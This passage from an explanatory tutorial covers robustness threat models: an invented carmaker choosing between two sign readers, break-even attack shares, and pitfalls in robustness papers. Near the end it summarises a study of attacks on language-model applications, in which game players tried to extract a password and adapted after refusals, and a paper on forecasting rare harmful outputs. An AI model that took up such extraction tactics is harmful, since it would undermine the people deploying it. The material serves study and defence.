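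A compromise between A and B can be the wrong choice at every value of q. Suppose a third invented reader, C, has an ordinary error of 1.2% and a norm-ball error of 70%, both between A's and B's. At q = 1/51, A and B each have a risk of about 2.25%, but C's is 2.55%. Each reader's risk is a straight line in q, so A also has a lower risk than C at every lower value of q, and B has a lower risk than C at every higher one.

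The break-even share also depends on how harmful each error is. Gilmer and colleagues note that losing an important email to a spam filter is worse than letting one spam message through. If an error under attack did the carmaker ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, B would be the better choice once q exceeded 1/501, or about 0.2%. If both kinds of error were equally harmful but a better attack raised B's norm-ball error to 80%, the break-even share would rise from 2% to 9%.

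Nobody knows q in advance, and it can change. Attackers may give up on a reader that resists them and target one that doesn't, so A might face more attacks than B. Goodfellow argues that it is usually too optimistic to assume that attackers are never present and too pessimistic to assume that they always are. A developer can at least calculate the break-even share and ask whether it is plausible. A share of one in 51, or about 2%, would be easy to believe for a spam filter but extraordinary for altered signs on most roads.

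### Choosing between the readers

The carmaker now runs three more tests, whose results are also invented.

| Test | Error of A | Error of B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs in dry weather | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Worst change in the norm ball | 90% | 40% |
| Best sticker attack after 100 practice attempts | 50% | 60% |
| Photographs taken in rain | 8% | 5% |
| Worst rotation of up to 30 degrees | 20% | 35% |

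B is better for local sensitivity, but A is better for security against vandals with stickers, whatever the share of attacks, because it makes fewer errors both with and without stickers. The 2% break-even share applies only to an attacker who can control the camera's pixels, so a carmaker that relied on the norm-ball score would choose the wrong reader.

For semantic generalisation, A does better on rotation and B on rain. If the two tests count equally, A's average error is 14% and B's is 20%, but a carmaker that cared mostly about weather would prefer B.

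The choice for safety depends on how often it rains and how much harm each error does. Suppose 10% of signs appear in rain. A then misreads 1.25% of all signs and B 1.85%. But cars take longer to stop on wet roads, so an error in rain may do more harm. If it does h times as much harm as an error in dry weather, the two readers carry equal risk when

$$0.9\times 0.5+0.1\times 8h = 0.9\times 1.5+0.1\times 5h \quad\Rightarrow\quad h=3$$

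Above that value, B is safer even though it makes more errors. The carmaker would still have to test the whole car.

Real tests can combine several of these conditions. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) tests how well a system detects stop signs that someone has altered, including in severe sun glare and in fog with low light. It also checks whether detection stays consistent as the car approaches the sign, and reports that small changes in the height of the sun can have a large effect.

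### Mismatches to look for in a paper

The participants in *Science of Safe AI* noted growing recognition that many robustness methods rely on narrow and artificial threat models. In their example, researchers limit changes to a norm ball, while real changes come from rain, fog or people altering the scene. A reader can check a paper for this and several related mismatches:

- The paper claims security but reports only a norm-ball score, although a real attacker could use stickers, crop the picture or start from a different one.
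- It tests a defence only with attacks designed for earlier defences, or gives the success rate of a single attempt when an attacker could make thousands.
- Its defence raises the ordinary error rate, and the researchers do not explain why the application can tolerate this. Gilmer and colleagues ask for such an explanation in any paper motivated by security.
- It claims safety without estimating how often the failures would occur in use or how much harm they would do.
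- It calls a whole vehicle safe on the basis of one network's accuracy.
- It claims that a model ignores meaningless changes, but tests only random noise, or uses an epsilon so large that some changes alter the true label.
- It claims that a model copes with new conditions, but the model trained on the same kinds of change that appear in the test.
- It compares scores that cover different inputs, such as all photographs for one model and only the correctly labelled ones for another.

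A norm-ball score is still good evidence in a paper about local sensitivity, and the paper does not need to describe an attacker with a plausible motive.

### Two papers that match their tests to their goals

Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025), in *Gandalf the Red*, study the security of applications built on language models. Their threat model separates attackers from ordinary users and follows each through a whole session, so an attacker can learn from one refusal before trying again. A defence succeeds against an attacker only if it blocks every attempt in the session. For ordinary users, the score is the share of sessions in which the defence blocks nothing. The developer then maximises

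$$V=(1-\lambda)Q+\lambda R$$

where Q measures security, R measures usefulness to ordinary users, and λ is the weight that the developer gives to usefulness. The formula resembles the one for the share of attacks, but λ expresses a preference, whereas q is a fact about the inputs.

To collect realistic attacks, Pfister and colleagues ran an online game in which players try to make a language model reveal a password, and gathered 279,000 attacks. Success is easy to check because the player either gets the password or does not. They also found that giving the model defensive instructions can worsen its answers to ordinary users without causing any refusals, so counting blocked requests does not always capture a defense's effect on those users. The game is an imperfect model of real attacks because the scores treat all successful attacks as equally severe and players may not behave like criminals.

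For safety, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* is a good match because it states how failures add up over a large number of requests. If p_i is the probability that request i leads to a harmful answer, the paper distinguishes three measures:

$$\max_i p_i, \qquad \Pr_x\big(p(x)>\tau\big), \qquad 1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

Three possible measures of risk are the risk from the single worst request, the share of requests whose risk exceeds a threshold τ, and the chance of at least one harmful answer to n requests. Suppose a model receives a million requests, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer. The risk from the worst request is then only one in a million and no request exceeds a threshold of 50%, but the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 63%.

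To forecast these risks, the researchers take the ten highest probabilities in a small test, transform them so that they should lie roughly on a straight line, and extend the line. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all their tests of this kind, the forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

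Like other estimates of rare failures, these forecasts depend on where the test requests come from. A developer can approximate actual use by sampling requests from a trial release, though users' habits may change later. For misuse, the paper tests only attackers who do not adapt.
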